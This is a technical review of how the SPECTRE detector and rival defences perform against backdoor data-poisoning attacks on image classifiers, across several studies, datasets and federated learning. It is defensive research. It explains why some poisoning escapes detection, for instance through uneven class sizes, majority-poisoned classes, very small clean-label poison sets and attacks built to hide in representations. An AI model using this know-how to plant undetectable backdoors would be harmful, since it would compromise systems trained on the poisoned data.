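SPECTRE was the only one of the four detectors that worked against every attack. Its worst result was on Blend, where it missed only about five images. Like the published algorithm, the tested version cleaned only the class with the highest QUE score, so it must also have picked the right class almost every time.

SPECTRE detected a somewhat smaller share of the poison when there was less of it. It removed 98.7% of 300 Blend images, 97.0% of 100, and 84% (42 images) of 50. In the last case, the eight remaining images were too few to keep the backdoor working, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 8.7%.

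Qi and colleagues also tested an attack with four patches, one per poisoned image. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the 150 poisoned images. This is encouraging because Hayase and colleagues' own attack with three single-pixel triggers had escaped SPECTRE for several pairs of classes. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, since Qi and colleagues used larger triggers and slightly more poisoned images, but the result shows that dividing the poison among several triggers isn't always enough to hide it.

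The later study by Qi and colleagues used ResNet-18 and covered nine standard attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT. SPECTRE found every poisoned image in six of them. It found 99.0% for SIG, a clean-label attack that uses the wave trigger of Barni and colleagues, 92.8% for ISSBA and 88.7% for the image-warping attack WaNet. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 5% in all nine cases. The poison rates were low because the study chose the smallest rate at which each attack still worked well.

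The appendix to this study confirms that its version of SPECTRE cleans the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores. From each of these classes, it deletes 1.5 times the total number of poisoned images, up to half the class. The SIG attack poisoned 1,000 images, so SPECTRE deleted 1,500 images from each of five classes. Of those 7,500 images, 990 were poisoned and 6,510 were clean. The deleted clean images made up 13.3% of the clean data, which matches the rate in the results. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.8% to 89.7%.

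### Traffic signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 39,211 training images in 43 classes. The average class has about 910 images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and the classes vary widely in size. The table shows the results of Qi and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests on this dataset. Trojan is another attack that uses a patch.

| Attack | Dataset poison rate | PCA defence | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success rate before | Success rate after SPECTRE |
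|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Trojan | 1% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Blend | 1% | 93.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 14.6% |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 91.6% | 78.5% | 98.3% | 100% | 1.1% |
| SIG | 2% | 61.2% | 64.3% | 39.1% | 52.9% | 35.2% |
| WaNet | 5% | 54.0% | 93.1% | 0% | 70.0% | 75.9% |
| TaCT | 0.5% | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |

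SPECTRE did very well on four attacks and badly on the other three. It found none of the images poisoned by WaNet or TaCT in any of the three runs.

On this dataset, the Blend attack sometimes succeeded even when a defence missed only a few of the approximately 390 poisoned images. SPECTRE missed about five on average, and the attack still succeeded 14.6% of the time after retraining. SCAn missed about 18, which left a success rate of 37.0%. The PCA defence missed about 25, which left a success rate of 72.9% even though it had detected 94% of the poisoned images.

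Qi and colleagues attribute SPECTRE's failures to weaker separation between poisoned and clean representations on traffic signs. As evidence, they plot the representations for Blend on both datasets. The plot shows that separation can vary, but Blend is one of the attacks SPECTRE detected on traffic signs, though at a higher poison rate than in the plot. The plot doesn't show why SPECTRE failed on TaCT.

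For TaCT, the other detectors' results count against this explanation. SCAn found all the poison while removing only 2.6% of the clean images. It uses trusted images, which SPECTRE doesn't have, but activation clustering found 99.5% of the poison without any. The PCA defence found 98.7%. It also removed a quarter of the clean data, but random deletion at that rate would have caught only about a quarter of the poison. Most of the poisoned images must therefore have stood out along the top principal direction of their class, even without whitening.

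The same attack gave almost the opposite results on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. SPECTRE found all the TaCT images, the PCA defence found 25.3%, and SCAn and activation clustering found none. Those three detectors did much better on traffic signs, where SPECTRE failed, so a general lack of separation between poisoned and clean images can't explain SPECTRE's failure there.

### Did SPECTRE clean the wrong classes?

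SPECTRE may have found nothing because it cleaned the wrong classes, which can't happen with the PCA defence. This explanation is an inference, because neither study by Qi and colleagues reports which classes SPECTRE cleaned, but several results support it.

In the ResNet-20 tests on traffic signs, Qi and colleagues allowed SPECTRE to clean only one class. It found all the BadNets images but none of the Blend, Dynamic or TaCT images. In the ResNet-18 tests, where it could clean about 21 classes, it found over 98% for both Blend and Dynamic. A higher poison rate doesn't explain the improvement on Dynamic, because the rate was 0.3% in both studies. The change of network might be part of the reason, but the signal was strong enough for other methods even with ResNet-20. The PCA defence found 96.2% of the Dynamic images, and activation clustering found 84.8% of the Blend images.

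In the three failed ResNet-20 tests, SPECTRE must have deleted far fewer images than its removal budget allowed. The poison rate was 0.3%, so the budget was 0.45% of the dataset. If SPECTRE had used its whole budget on clean images, the false removal rate would have been about 0.45%, but it was only 0.1%. A limit of half the class, like the one in the later study, could explain this if the chosen class was very small. It could not explain it if SPECTRE chose the target class, because half of the poisoned images in that class alone would be 0.15% of the dataset.

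A third study, *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), compared twelve defences on fourteen attacks. On traffic signs, SPECTRE found at least 83% of the poison in each of the thirteen attacks tested, including every poisoned WaNet image. Its false removal rate was about 29.5%, almost the same as the PCA defence's. This suggests that this version of SPECTRE also deleted a fixed number of images from every class, so it never had to choose which class to clean.

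The table compares SPECTRE's detection rates on traffic signs in the three studies. Zhang and colleagues call the Dynamic attack "Input-aware".

| Attack | Qi and colleagues, ResNet-20: one class cleaned | Qi and colleagues, ResNet-18: half the classes | Zhang and colleagues: apparently every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Blend | 0% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 0% | 98.3% | 100% |
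| TaCT | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| SIG | not tested | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| WaNet | not tested | 0% | 100% |

Apart from a small difference for BadNets, detection never gets worse as SPECTRE cleans more classes. One would expect this pattern if class selection were the weak step, but the studies also used different poison rates and training set-ups, so the comparison isn't controlled.

### Why uneven classes could cause this

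Setting aside the same number of images from every class can raise the average QUE score q of a small clean class above that of the real target. In the TaCT test, which had 196 poisoned images, the program would set aside up to 294 images per class. In a clean Gaussian class of 2,000, that is 15% of the images, enough to raise the whitened variance along one direction to about 1.9. In a clean class of 300, the program would reach its limit of half the class, and the variance would rise to about 7.

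Real classes aren't Gaussian, and the QUE score spreads its weight over several directions, so the effect on q would be smaller than these numbers suggest. But a target class would still need a strong signal to outrank many small classes.

This would also explain why SPECTRE caught only BadNets with ResNet-20. Qi and colleagues measured separation on CIFAR-10 with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. BadNets had the highest score of the six attacks, 0.47, while TaCT and Blend had the lowest, 0.29 and 0.26. BadNets also had a higher poison rate than the other attacks in the traffic-sign comparison, 0.5% rather than 0.3%, which would have strengthened its signal.

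The ResNet-18 results for TaCT are consistent with small classes crowding out the target. SPECTRE removed 5.5% of the clean images, or about 2,150. That averages about 100 for each of the 21 classes, roughly a third of the budget. Either most of the chosen classes were small enough for the limit to apply, or the program cleaned fewer classes than the appendix describes.

SPECTRE may instead have chosen the target class but ranked every poisoned image too low to delete. Hayase and colleagues found rankings this bad in three of their attacks on other pairs of classes, so this explanation can't be ruled out. An easy test would be to run only the detection step on the known target class. If SPECTRE then found the TaCT images, the fault would lie in the class search, not in the whitening or scoring.

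Cleaning every class would avoid the search for the target class, but on traffic signs it removes many clean images. The PCA defence, which cleans every class, had a false removal rate between 17.8% and 49.8% in the ResNet-18 tests. A better search would account for class size, for example by comparing each class's q with how high q normally gets in a clean class with the same number of images.

### WaNet, SIG and the size of the target class

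At a dataset poison rate of 5%, WaNet puts about 1,960 poisoned images in the target class, more than twice the number of clean images in an average traffic-sign class. Most of the target class was therefore poisoned, unless it was unusually large.

Robust estimation assumes most of the data are clean. If most of a class is poisoned, the estimator may treat the poisoned images as normal and the clean ones as outliers. SPECTRE could then miss all the poison even after choosing the right class. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet attack added about 2,500 poisoned images to a class of nearly 5,000 clean ones, so the clean images were still the majority, and SPECTRE found most of the poison.

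Against WaNet, the PCA defence detected 54.0% of the poisoned images but also removed 49.7% of the clean ones, which is little better than deleting images at random. SCAn did much better, finding 93.1% of the poison and removing only 1.6% of the clean images. Its trusted images may have helped, because they show what clean data look like even when poison dominates the class.

The results for SIG are harder to interpret. SPECTRE's detection rate averaged 39.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points. These figures would fit one run that found nothing and two that found about 59%, although other combinations are possible. If the program chose the target class in two of the runs, it would have deleted half the images in that class, unless the class had more than about 2,350 images. A detection rate of 59% would then be only slightly better than deleting images at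 random. The PCA defence did no better, finding 61.2% of the poison while deleting half of the clean data.

The small traffic-sign classes could also have made the covariance harder to estimate. A class of 910 images gives the robust estimator less than a fifth of the data it has on CIFAR-10. But SPECTRE found almost all the poison in four of the seven attacks, presumably with the same target class, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

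Qi and colleagues also tested SPECTRE on Imagenette, which has ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with no more than about 1,300 images each. They used a Blend attack and an attack with a Firefox logo as the trigger. SPECTRE found every poisoned image in both, while the PCA defence found 21.4% and 70.2%, and the other two detectors found none. Imagenette's classes are small but similar in size, so these results again suggest that small classes alone don't make SPECTRE fail and that uneven class sizes are more of a problem.

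In the Firefox test on Imagenette, SPECTRE removed an oddly high 9.9% of the clean images. The poison rate was 1%, so a perfect detector with a budget of 1.5% would have removed about 0.5% of them. SPECTRE seems to have deleted images from several classes, even though the study's stated rule was to clean only one.

### How much the fourteen-attack comparison adds

In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found all the poisoned examples in eleven of fourteen attacks and 80% in two others. It failed completely only on Reflection, which blends a reflection into the image.

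However, the tests seem to have been very small, judging by the percentages. On CIFAR-10, the detection rates of SPECTRE and the PCA defence are almost all multiples of 20%. Whenever detection falls by 20 percentage points, the false removal rate rises by exactly 0.1 points. This would happen with five poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones if the program always deleted 70 images, seven from each class. On traffic signs, the figures fit six poisoned images among 1,290 clean ones, with nine images deleted from each of the 43 classes.

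If this reading is right, each traffic-sign class had only 30 clean images. That is far too few to estimate a covariance in 50 dimensions, so SPECTRE must have used very few dimensions or a poor estimate. The class poison ratio was also high (20%). Deleting nine of the 36 images in the target class at random would have removed a quarter of the poison on average.

In total, leaving out the clean-label attack CL, whose figures don't fit the same pattern, SPECTRE would have found 58 of 65 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, compared with 40 for the PCA defence. On traffic signs, both would have found 74 of 78. The perfect WaNet score on traffic signs, probably six images out of six, shows that SPECTRE can detect this attack under favourable conditions, but not that it would do so on the full dataset.

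Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors like SPECTRE work best when an attack has high linearity, meaning that the outputs of the neurons involved in the backdoor change in proportion to their inputs. Their results for SPECTRE don't follow this pattern closely. Reflection has a linearity of 0.88, but SPECTRE found all the poisoned examples in several attacks with lower scores, including SIG at 0.77. It also found 80% of the poisoned examples in the Composite attack, which has the lowest score, 0.68. On traffic signs, it found 83.3% of the Reflection images.

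The same attack can be easy or hard to detect, depending on how the test is set up. For WaNet on traffic signs, the detection rate can be 0% or 100%, depending on the number of images, the poison rate and the rule for choosing classes. Anyone comparing benchmarks needs to know these settings and especially the false removal rate, which often shows what the program actually did.

### Clean-label attacks with very little poison

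Newer clean-label attacks need far fewer images than the attacks in these tests. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lightens and darkens alternate pixels in a few pictures of the target class, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 255. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 95.7% with 20 such images and 74.4% with one.

Yang and colleagues don't include SPECTRE among the seven defences in their main comparison. Their references don't include the SPECTRE paper either, so they probably didn't test it among the twelve further defences in their appendix. The failures they report are therefore those of other defences.

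One result that is still relevant comes from Beatrix, a detector that uses 30 trusted images per class to look for signs that a class's representations form two different groups. The poisoned CIFAR-10 class scored 1.3, well below the detection threshold of about 7.4. In a two-dimensional plot of Beatrix's features, the poisoned images largely overlapped with the clean ones. SPECTRE might use information that such a plot loses, but the result suggests that the separation between poisoned and clean images is weak.

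Having so few poisoned images would also make detection harder. Twenty images are 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class. If they lay five clean standard deviations from the average clean image, they would raise the variance in that direction by only about 0.1, which a modest error in the covariance estimate could hide. To raise the variance from 1 to 1.6, as 125 images did in the earlier 50-dimensional example, they would have to be about 12 standard deviations away.

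SPECTRE has worked against clean-label attacks that poison few images, including one that used 62 images and succeeded 86% of the time. But the older attacks hardly work with 20 images. When Yang and colleagues tested the attack of Turner and colleagues with that number of images and the same limit on pixel changes as the newer attack, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. SPECTRE's good results on older clean-label attacks are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attack this small.

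Partial detection would also be less useful than it was against Blend, where SPECTRE could miss eight of 50 poisoned images and still remove most of the backdoor. If a single poisoned image can give the attack a 74% success rate, a defence that finds 19 of 20 has probably not removed the backdoor.

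## Tests against attacks designed to hide in the representations

Most of the attacks described so far leave poisoned and clean images separated in representation space because they were not designed to prevent it. Other attacks are designed to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones there. Qi and colleagues created two of these, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, for their latent-separability study, in which SPECTRE missed nearly all the poison. In the later ResNet-18 study by largely the same group, SPECTRE found most of the poison from these attacks on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and different rules for choosing which classes to clean, so the network may not fully explain the improvement.

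### How much poison SPECTRE found

With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed 6.9% of the Adap-Blend images and none of the Adap-Patch images. After retraining, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% without a defence, and Adap-Patch succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 97.5%. With ResNet-18, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the Adap-Blend images and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch images. The success rate fell from 84.8% to 3.9% for Adap-Blend and from 100% to 1.1% for Adap-Patch.

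The table gives the detection rates for all the tests in the two studies. It includes the PCA defence, which doesn't have to find the target class.

| Dataset and network | Classes SPECTRE cleaned | SPECTRE, Adap-Blend | SPECTRE, Adap-Patch | PCA defence, Adap-Blend | PCA defence, Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1 | 6.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 | 90.2% | 77.8% | 51.6% | 1.1% |
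| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-20 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 7.1% | 14.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-20 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 74.4% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | about 21 | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 64.7% |

The hiding clearly helped attacks evade SPECTRE on ResNet-20. SPECTRE found 96.4% of the ordinary Blend images on that network and 94.7% of the poison in Adap-Patch without the hiding. When Qi and colleagues added the hiding to an m-way attack, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 64.0% to 10.0%, and the attack's success rate after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%.

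The zero detection rates on traffic signs are weaker evidence because SPECTRE also missed several ordinary attacks there. Imagenette is a better test because its classes are evenly sized. On Imagenette, SPECTRE found every image poisoned by the ordinary Blend attack but none poisoned by Adap-Blend at the same poison rate.

### The silhouette score

Qi and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores for the two hidden attacks. For one example, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own group and b its average distance from the members of the other group. Its score is

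(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for the whole class is the average over its examples. If an example is on average 5 units from its own group and 10 from the other, it scores 0.5. A score near 0 means that the two groups overlap almost completely. The calculation requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so an experimenter can use it but a defender can't.

With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the six standard attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47. Adap-Blend scored 0.11 and Adap-Patch 0.09, so a typical image was only about 10% closer to its own group than to the other.

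The silhouette score predicts the results of the PCA defence well. Ranking the eight attacks by this score gives the same order as ranking them by the share of poison the defence removed, except that CL and Dynamic swap places. This makes sense because the score and the defence both use distances in the original representation space.

SPECTRE measures distances after whitening, so a low silhouette score doesn't necessarily mean that it will fail. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the poisoned examples were five units away along the narrow axis, and whitening with the correct covariance exposed them. Yet the silhouette score would be only about 0.1, much the same as Adap-Blend's, because the wide axis dominates the distances. The low scores therefore explain why the PCA defence found so little, but they don't show whether SPECTRE failed for the same reason.

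### Why the two CIFAR-10 results differ

In the later study, Qi and colleagues report that the standard ResNet-18 separates the Adap-Blend images much more strongly than ResNet-20 does. Their evidence is a plot of both networks' representations. They don't give silhouette scores for ResNet-18, and the plot doesn't cover Adap-Patch.

Judging by the false removal rates, the two studies also differed in how many classes SPECTRE cleaned. In the ResNet-20 study, it deleted 225 images from one class. If all were clean, the false removal rate would be 225/49,850, or 0.45%, which agrees with the reported 0.5%. In the ResNet-18 study, it deleted 225 images from each of five classes. Against Adap-Blend, about 135 of these 1,125 images were poisoned and the other 990 were clean, which gives the reported rate of 2.0%.

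SPECTRE therefore had a total removal budget five times as large with ResNet-18. But the extra deletions all came from other classes, so they couldn't have improved its ranking of images within the target class. Against each attack, SPECTRE deleted 225 of the about 5,150 images in that class, and it caught 135 of the 150 Adap-Blend images and 117 of the 150 Adap-Patch images. Random deletion would have caught six or seven. The ResNet-18 representations must have contained a real signal, and SPECTRE used it well. The PCA defence also deleted 225 images from the target class but caught fewer than two of the Adap-Patch images on average.

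The larger budget could have changed whether SPECTRE cleaned the target class at all. With ResNet-20, SPECTRE had to rank that class first out of ten to clean it, while with ResNet-18 the class only had to be in the top five. Several of the zeros look like failures of this search. Even random deletion from the target class would have removed about 4.4% of the poison, so a rate of exactly zero over repeated runs suggests that SPECTRE was cleaning a different class. Alternatively, SPECTRE could have consistently given poisoned images lower scores than typical clean ones.

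The VGG-16 results make the search look especially doubtful. The PCA defence removed more than half the poison from both attacks, so many of the poisoned images stood out along the top principal direction of the target class, yet SPECTRE removed none. VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 produce representations with 512 and 1,280 entries, compared with 64 for this version of ResNet-20. If a larger network were enough to expose the poison to SPECTRE, SPECTRE would probably have found at least some of it with these two.

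The network also appears to have affected detection. The PCA defence used the same deletion rule in both studies, but its detection rate for Adap-Blend rose from 13.3% with ResNet-20 to 51.6% with ResNet-18. This rise agrees with the plot, though the ResNet-18 rate varied widely between runs. For Adap-Patch, the defence's rate fell from 10.0% to 1.1%, so any improvement in separation was not along the top principal direction.

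The studies also list different attack settings, but the rows for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch appear to be swapped in the later list, possibly through a typing error. On traffic signs, the PCA defence had the same false removal rates in both studies, 17.9% for Adap-Blend and 25.4% for Adap-Patch. These rates depend on the number of poisoned images, so that number was probably the same in both studies.

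Both the network and the class-selection rule probably contributed, but the published results can't show how much each did. Running SPECTRE with ResNet-20 on the five highest-ranked classes, or with ResNet-18 on only one, would separate the two effects. Either experiment would be fairly quick to run. Qi and colleagues have published their code, which requires the programming language Julia for SPECTRE. They estimate that the entire comparison on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs takes about 100 hours of computing.

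### How well the poison can hide

Qi and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images with the target label from 50 to 1,000 and found that both attacks were considerably easier to detect when the number was large. Their explanation is that a pattern shared by so many images stands out statistically, so the network learns a strong response to it despite the attacker's efforts.

Planting fewer images also makes Adap-Blend less effective. It succeeded only 18.1% of the time with 50 images, 58.2% with 100 and 76.5% with 150. SPECTRE found at most 6.9% of the poisoned images at these three sizes, so Adap-Blend both works and stays hidden only within a fairly narrow range. The range is wider for Adap-Patch, which succeeded 75.1% of the time with 50 images, of which SPECTRE found only three.

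Qi and colleagues checked how well the attacks hid the poisoned images by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the best boundary between two groups, to images labeled as poisoned or clean. The two groups lay much closer together than in ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed.

Some of that difference could be due to chance. A classifier trained on the labels can always find a direction in which the groups differ a little, even if both come from the same Gaussian distribution. With 150 poisoned images in a 64-dimensional space, the groups' averages would then lie roughly 0.7 standard deviations apart along the best-fitting direction, measured on the images used to fit it. Testing the boundary on new poisoned images would show how much of the difference was real.

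A real difference might still be too small for SPECTRE to detect, since it has to find the direction of the difference without labels. A modest error in the covariance estimate could hide the difference, as in the earlier example of groups separated by two standard deviations of the clean data.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues argue that the defender shouldn't have to accept whatever representations the attack produces. The defender controls the training, and the network used for detection doesn't need to be good at classifying images. It only needs to treat poisoned and clean examples differently. Their method, confusion training, uses a small set of clean images to make a network forget how to recognise ordinary ones:

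1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect images with their given labels and trusted clean images with random wrong labels. Choose new wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them, and give the trusted images 19 times as much weight.
3. Keep the suspect images that the network fits best, and repeat the first two steps on this smaller set. The default is six rounds, with the last using only 1% of the data.
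4. Look for classes whose representations fit two groups much better than one. In these classes, remove every image whose label the final network still predicts.

The wrong labels destroy the connection between ordinary features, such as antlers, and the correct class, but not the one between the trigger and the target class, because none of the trusted images contain the trigger. The final network therefore misclassifies most clean images but still assigns the poisoned ones to the target class. Each round also increases the proportion of poisoned images in the remaining data, which strengthens the response to the trigger.

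In comparisons using ResNet-18, confusion training did better than SPECTRE on both hidden attacks. On CIFAR-10, it found 96.2% of the Adap-Blend images and 96.0% of the Adap-Patch images. On traffic signs, it found 98.3% and 94.2%, while SPECTRE found none. Across these four tests, confusion training removed 1.6% to 3.5% of the clean images, and neither attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time after retraining.

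SPECTRE received the true number of poisoned images. Confusion training didn't need this number, but it received 2,000 clean images from the same source as the test data. These images don't have to come with labels, because the network trained in the first step can label them.

With only 250 clean images, confusion training still found 92.7% of the Adap-Blend images and 84.3% of the Adap-Patch images on CIFAR-10. But it also deleted 21.4% and 17.2% of the clean training data, respectively. Accuracy after retraining stayed just under 92%, so this loss may be acceptable when data are plentiful.

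The method also handles some cases that SPECTRE's design makes difficult. In an all-to-all attack, where every class contains poison, it found 86.6% of the poisoned images and reduced the attack's success rate to 5.7%. SPECTRE's search would be very slow with the 1,000 classes in the full ImageNet dataset. On that dataset's 1.3 million images, the method found at least 99.5% of the poison in three standard attacks and removed only 0.1% of the clean images.

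Confusion training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, about twice as long as the PCA defence, which took 77. Qi and colleagues got stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, but the method often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which they attribute to these networks being harder to train. The method also has no guarantee against an attacker who knows about it. It assumes that the network can still learn the backdoor when it can no longer recognise ordinary features, and an attacker could try to make the backdoor depend on those features.

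Tests by other groups have given weaker results. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, tried confusion training on CIFAR-10 with another network, EfficientNetV2. Confusion training found all the TaCT images without flagging any clean ones. But it found only 78.6% of the Adap-Blend images while flagging 58.9% of the clean ones, and 66.0% of the Adap-Patch images while flagging 28.1% of the clean ones. The researchers used the default settings from the published code, which may not have suited that network.

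*RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector with formal guarantees, reports detection rates of 86.7% for Adap-Blend and 84.0% for Adap-Patch, with false removal rates of 6.5% and 4.3%. However, the attacks don't seem to have been well hidden in these tests. Activation clustering found 88.0% and 91.7% of the poison, but none in any of the tests by Qi and colleagues, so tests of attacks with the same name can differ in difficulty.

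### Later detectors

Guo and colleagues also change the training, but their method, LFPD, pulls the representations of similar-looking images together. It finds ten corner-like points in each image, counts how many match between pairs of images, and adds a term to the training loss that moves strongly matching pairs closer. Poisoned images share parts of a trigger, so they should gather into a group away from the clean ones.

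LFPD's detection step is closely related to SPECTRE. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the representations of trusted clean images in each class and flags training images with low probability under it. Within a class, this ranks images by the squared length of their representations after whitening with the clean covariance, as the QUE score does when α = 0. LFPD uses the trusted images in place of robust estimation, and its extra training term is meant to create the separation that whitening alone can't.

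On CIFAR-10, LFPD found every Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch image and flagged at most 0.2% of the clean ones. These are the best results for the two attacks, but they come from one dataset and one network. Guo and colleagues also chose each method's threshold to maximise the detection rate minus the false removal rate. That requires knowing which images are poisoned, so a real defender would have to set the threshold another way. Guo and colleagues didn't test SPECTRE. LFPD's corner matching may also work less well for triggers without distinct corners, such as a faint wave.

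*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents Telltale, a detector that doesn't use representations. Telltale records each example's training loss after every pass through the data, because the loss can change differently for poisoned and clean examples. It keeps only the losses recorded after training has settled, compresses them and applies a Fourier transform, which describes them by their frequencies. A clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance then picks out the poisoned examples.

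Telltale needs neither trusted images nor an assumed poison rate, two of the main requirements of the other methods. Gao and colleagues compared it with confusion training on Narcissus, a clean-label attack that poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-10, or 25 images. Telltale found about 96% of them, while confusion training found 12%, or three images. On unpoisoned data, Telltale removed 1.2% of the images and confusion training removed 6.6%.

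The Telltale paper didn't test SPECTRE, on the grounds that confusion training and ASSET, another recent detector, had already outperformed it. The paper also lists SPECTRE among the methods that need clean data, but the published algorithm doesn't need any. In the closest available comparison, on traffic signs, Telltale found 99.2% of the poison in an attack that, like TaCT, worked only on images from one source class. SPECTRE had found none of the TaCT images. The attack settings and training were different, so this only suggests that Telltale copes better with uneven classes.

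Telltale's good results depend on several processing steps. In one test, the false removal rate rose to 40.1% when Gao and colleagues left out the Fourier transform, and to 35.3% when they left out the compression step.

Poison that is hard to find in the network's last layer may still be detectable in other layers. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes a detector that examines the outputs of all the convolutional and linear layers and uses 200 clean images per class. The tests used ResNet-20, the network on which SPECTRE had failed, and covered both hidden attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. At least 94.0% of the images the detector flagged were poisoned.

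That figure comes from test sets with 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images, a much higher proportion of poison than in a typical training set. If the detector found 92% of the poison at that precision, it would flag about 6% of clean images. At those rates, it would remove about 138 of 150 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, along with nearly 3,000 clean ones.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents HTell, which tests whether a trained network has a backdoor and identifies the class it targets. HTell correctly identified the target class in 87 of 88 networks attacked with Adap-Patch or another attack called LOTUS, and it raised false alarms on three of 88 clean networks. It doesn't identify individual poisoned examples, so it can't clean a dataset by itself, but it could supply the target class to SPECTRE. SPECTRE could then skip its own search for the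 class, which probably caused some of its failures, although it would still have to rank the poisoned images correctly within that class.

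## Trials in federated learning, dataset distillation and code models

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE for a fixed set of labelled images, which the defender can inspect in full and use to retrain the network from scratch. Researchers have tried SPECTRE or its components in settings that lack some of these features. In federated learning, the server never receives the training data, and training may continue indefinitely. Dataset distillation can reduce a class to ten synthetic images. Models that generate text or code often have no classes to examine.

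### Filtering clients in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains it briefly on private data and returns an update, which the server combines with the others. Because the server can't see the clients' images, it has no way to delete poisoned ones, but it can ignore suspicious clients.

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop SPECTRE, adapted it to score clients instead of images. One version, G-SPECTRE, uses each client's gradient, the direction in which that client's data would change the model. The other, R-SPECTRE, uses the average representation of each client's examples with the target label. Both use a fixed k instead of searching for one.

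Averaging can make poison easier to detect. In the main tests on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an honest client had about ten images of each digit. A malicious client had ten sevens marked with a black square and labelled "1", so its average for that label contained only poisoned images. If images vary independently, an average over ten has about a third of the standard deviation of a single image, while the shift caused by the trigger stays the same. A gap of two standard deviations between individual images would become about six between clients. But the filter must then estimate a covariance from only 50 clients per round.

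### Backdoor leakage

Missing a few poisoned images did little harm in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, because the retrained network saw too few of them to learn the trigger. Federated training can continue indefinitely, so the poisoned updates that a filter misses accumulate. If 3% of clients are malicious, a round with 50 clients includes 1.5 poisoned updates on average, or 18,000 over 12,000 rounds. A filter that caught 99% of them would still let 180 through. Honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their updates may do little to undo the damage.

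Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. With 3% malicious clients, the attack success rate on EMNIST approached 100% within 12,000 rounds against every existing defence they tested. These included both versions of SPECTRE and several defences that limit the size of updates or add noise to them. SPECTRE delayed the backdoor longest but did not prevent it. Attack success rates against existing defences also rose to around 100% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 70% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

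One defense is to stop training before the network learns the backdoor. On EMNIST with 3% malicious clients, the network reached 99% accuracy on ordinary digits while the attack still succeeded at most 1% of the time. But with 25% malicious clients, the network learned the backdoor faster than the digits. Early stopping therefore works only if few poisoned updates get through, which a filter can help ensure.

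### Shadow learning

Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called shadow learning, which trains two networks:

1. The backbone model trains on updates from all clients, including malicious ones, and never stops. It learns the backdoor.
2. Once the backbone's accuracy on the target label has settled, the server fits SPECTRE's filter to the clients' average representations.
3. The shadow model starts from random weights and trains only on clients that pass the filter. The server stops training it when its accuracy on the target label levels off.
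4. At test time, the backbone classifies each input. If it predicts the target label, the shadow model makes the final decision. Otherwise the backbone's prediction stands.
5. If the backbone's accuracy on the target label later changes by more than two percentage points, the server trains a new shadow model, because the data have probably changed.

The backdoor makes the backbone predict the target label, so only those predictions need a second check. For all other labels, the system can use a network trained on all the past data.

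The table compares attack success rates for shadow learning and R-SPECTRE, which uses the same kind of filter without early stopping or a second network.

| Dataset | R-SPECTRE, 15% malicious | Shadow learning, 15% malicious | R-SPECTRE, 45% malicious | Shadow learning, 45% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 99.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 1.4% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 7.7% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
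| Tiny ImageNet | 55.2% | 7.2% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

With 3% malicious clients, shadow learning kept the attack's success rate at or below 3% on all four datasets. Its accuracy on ordinary EMNIST digits was above 99.5% even with 45% malicious clients.

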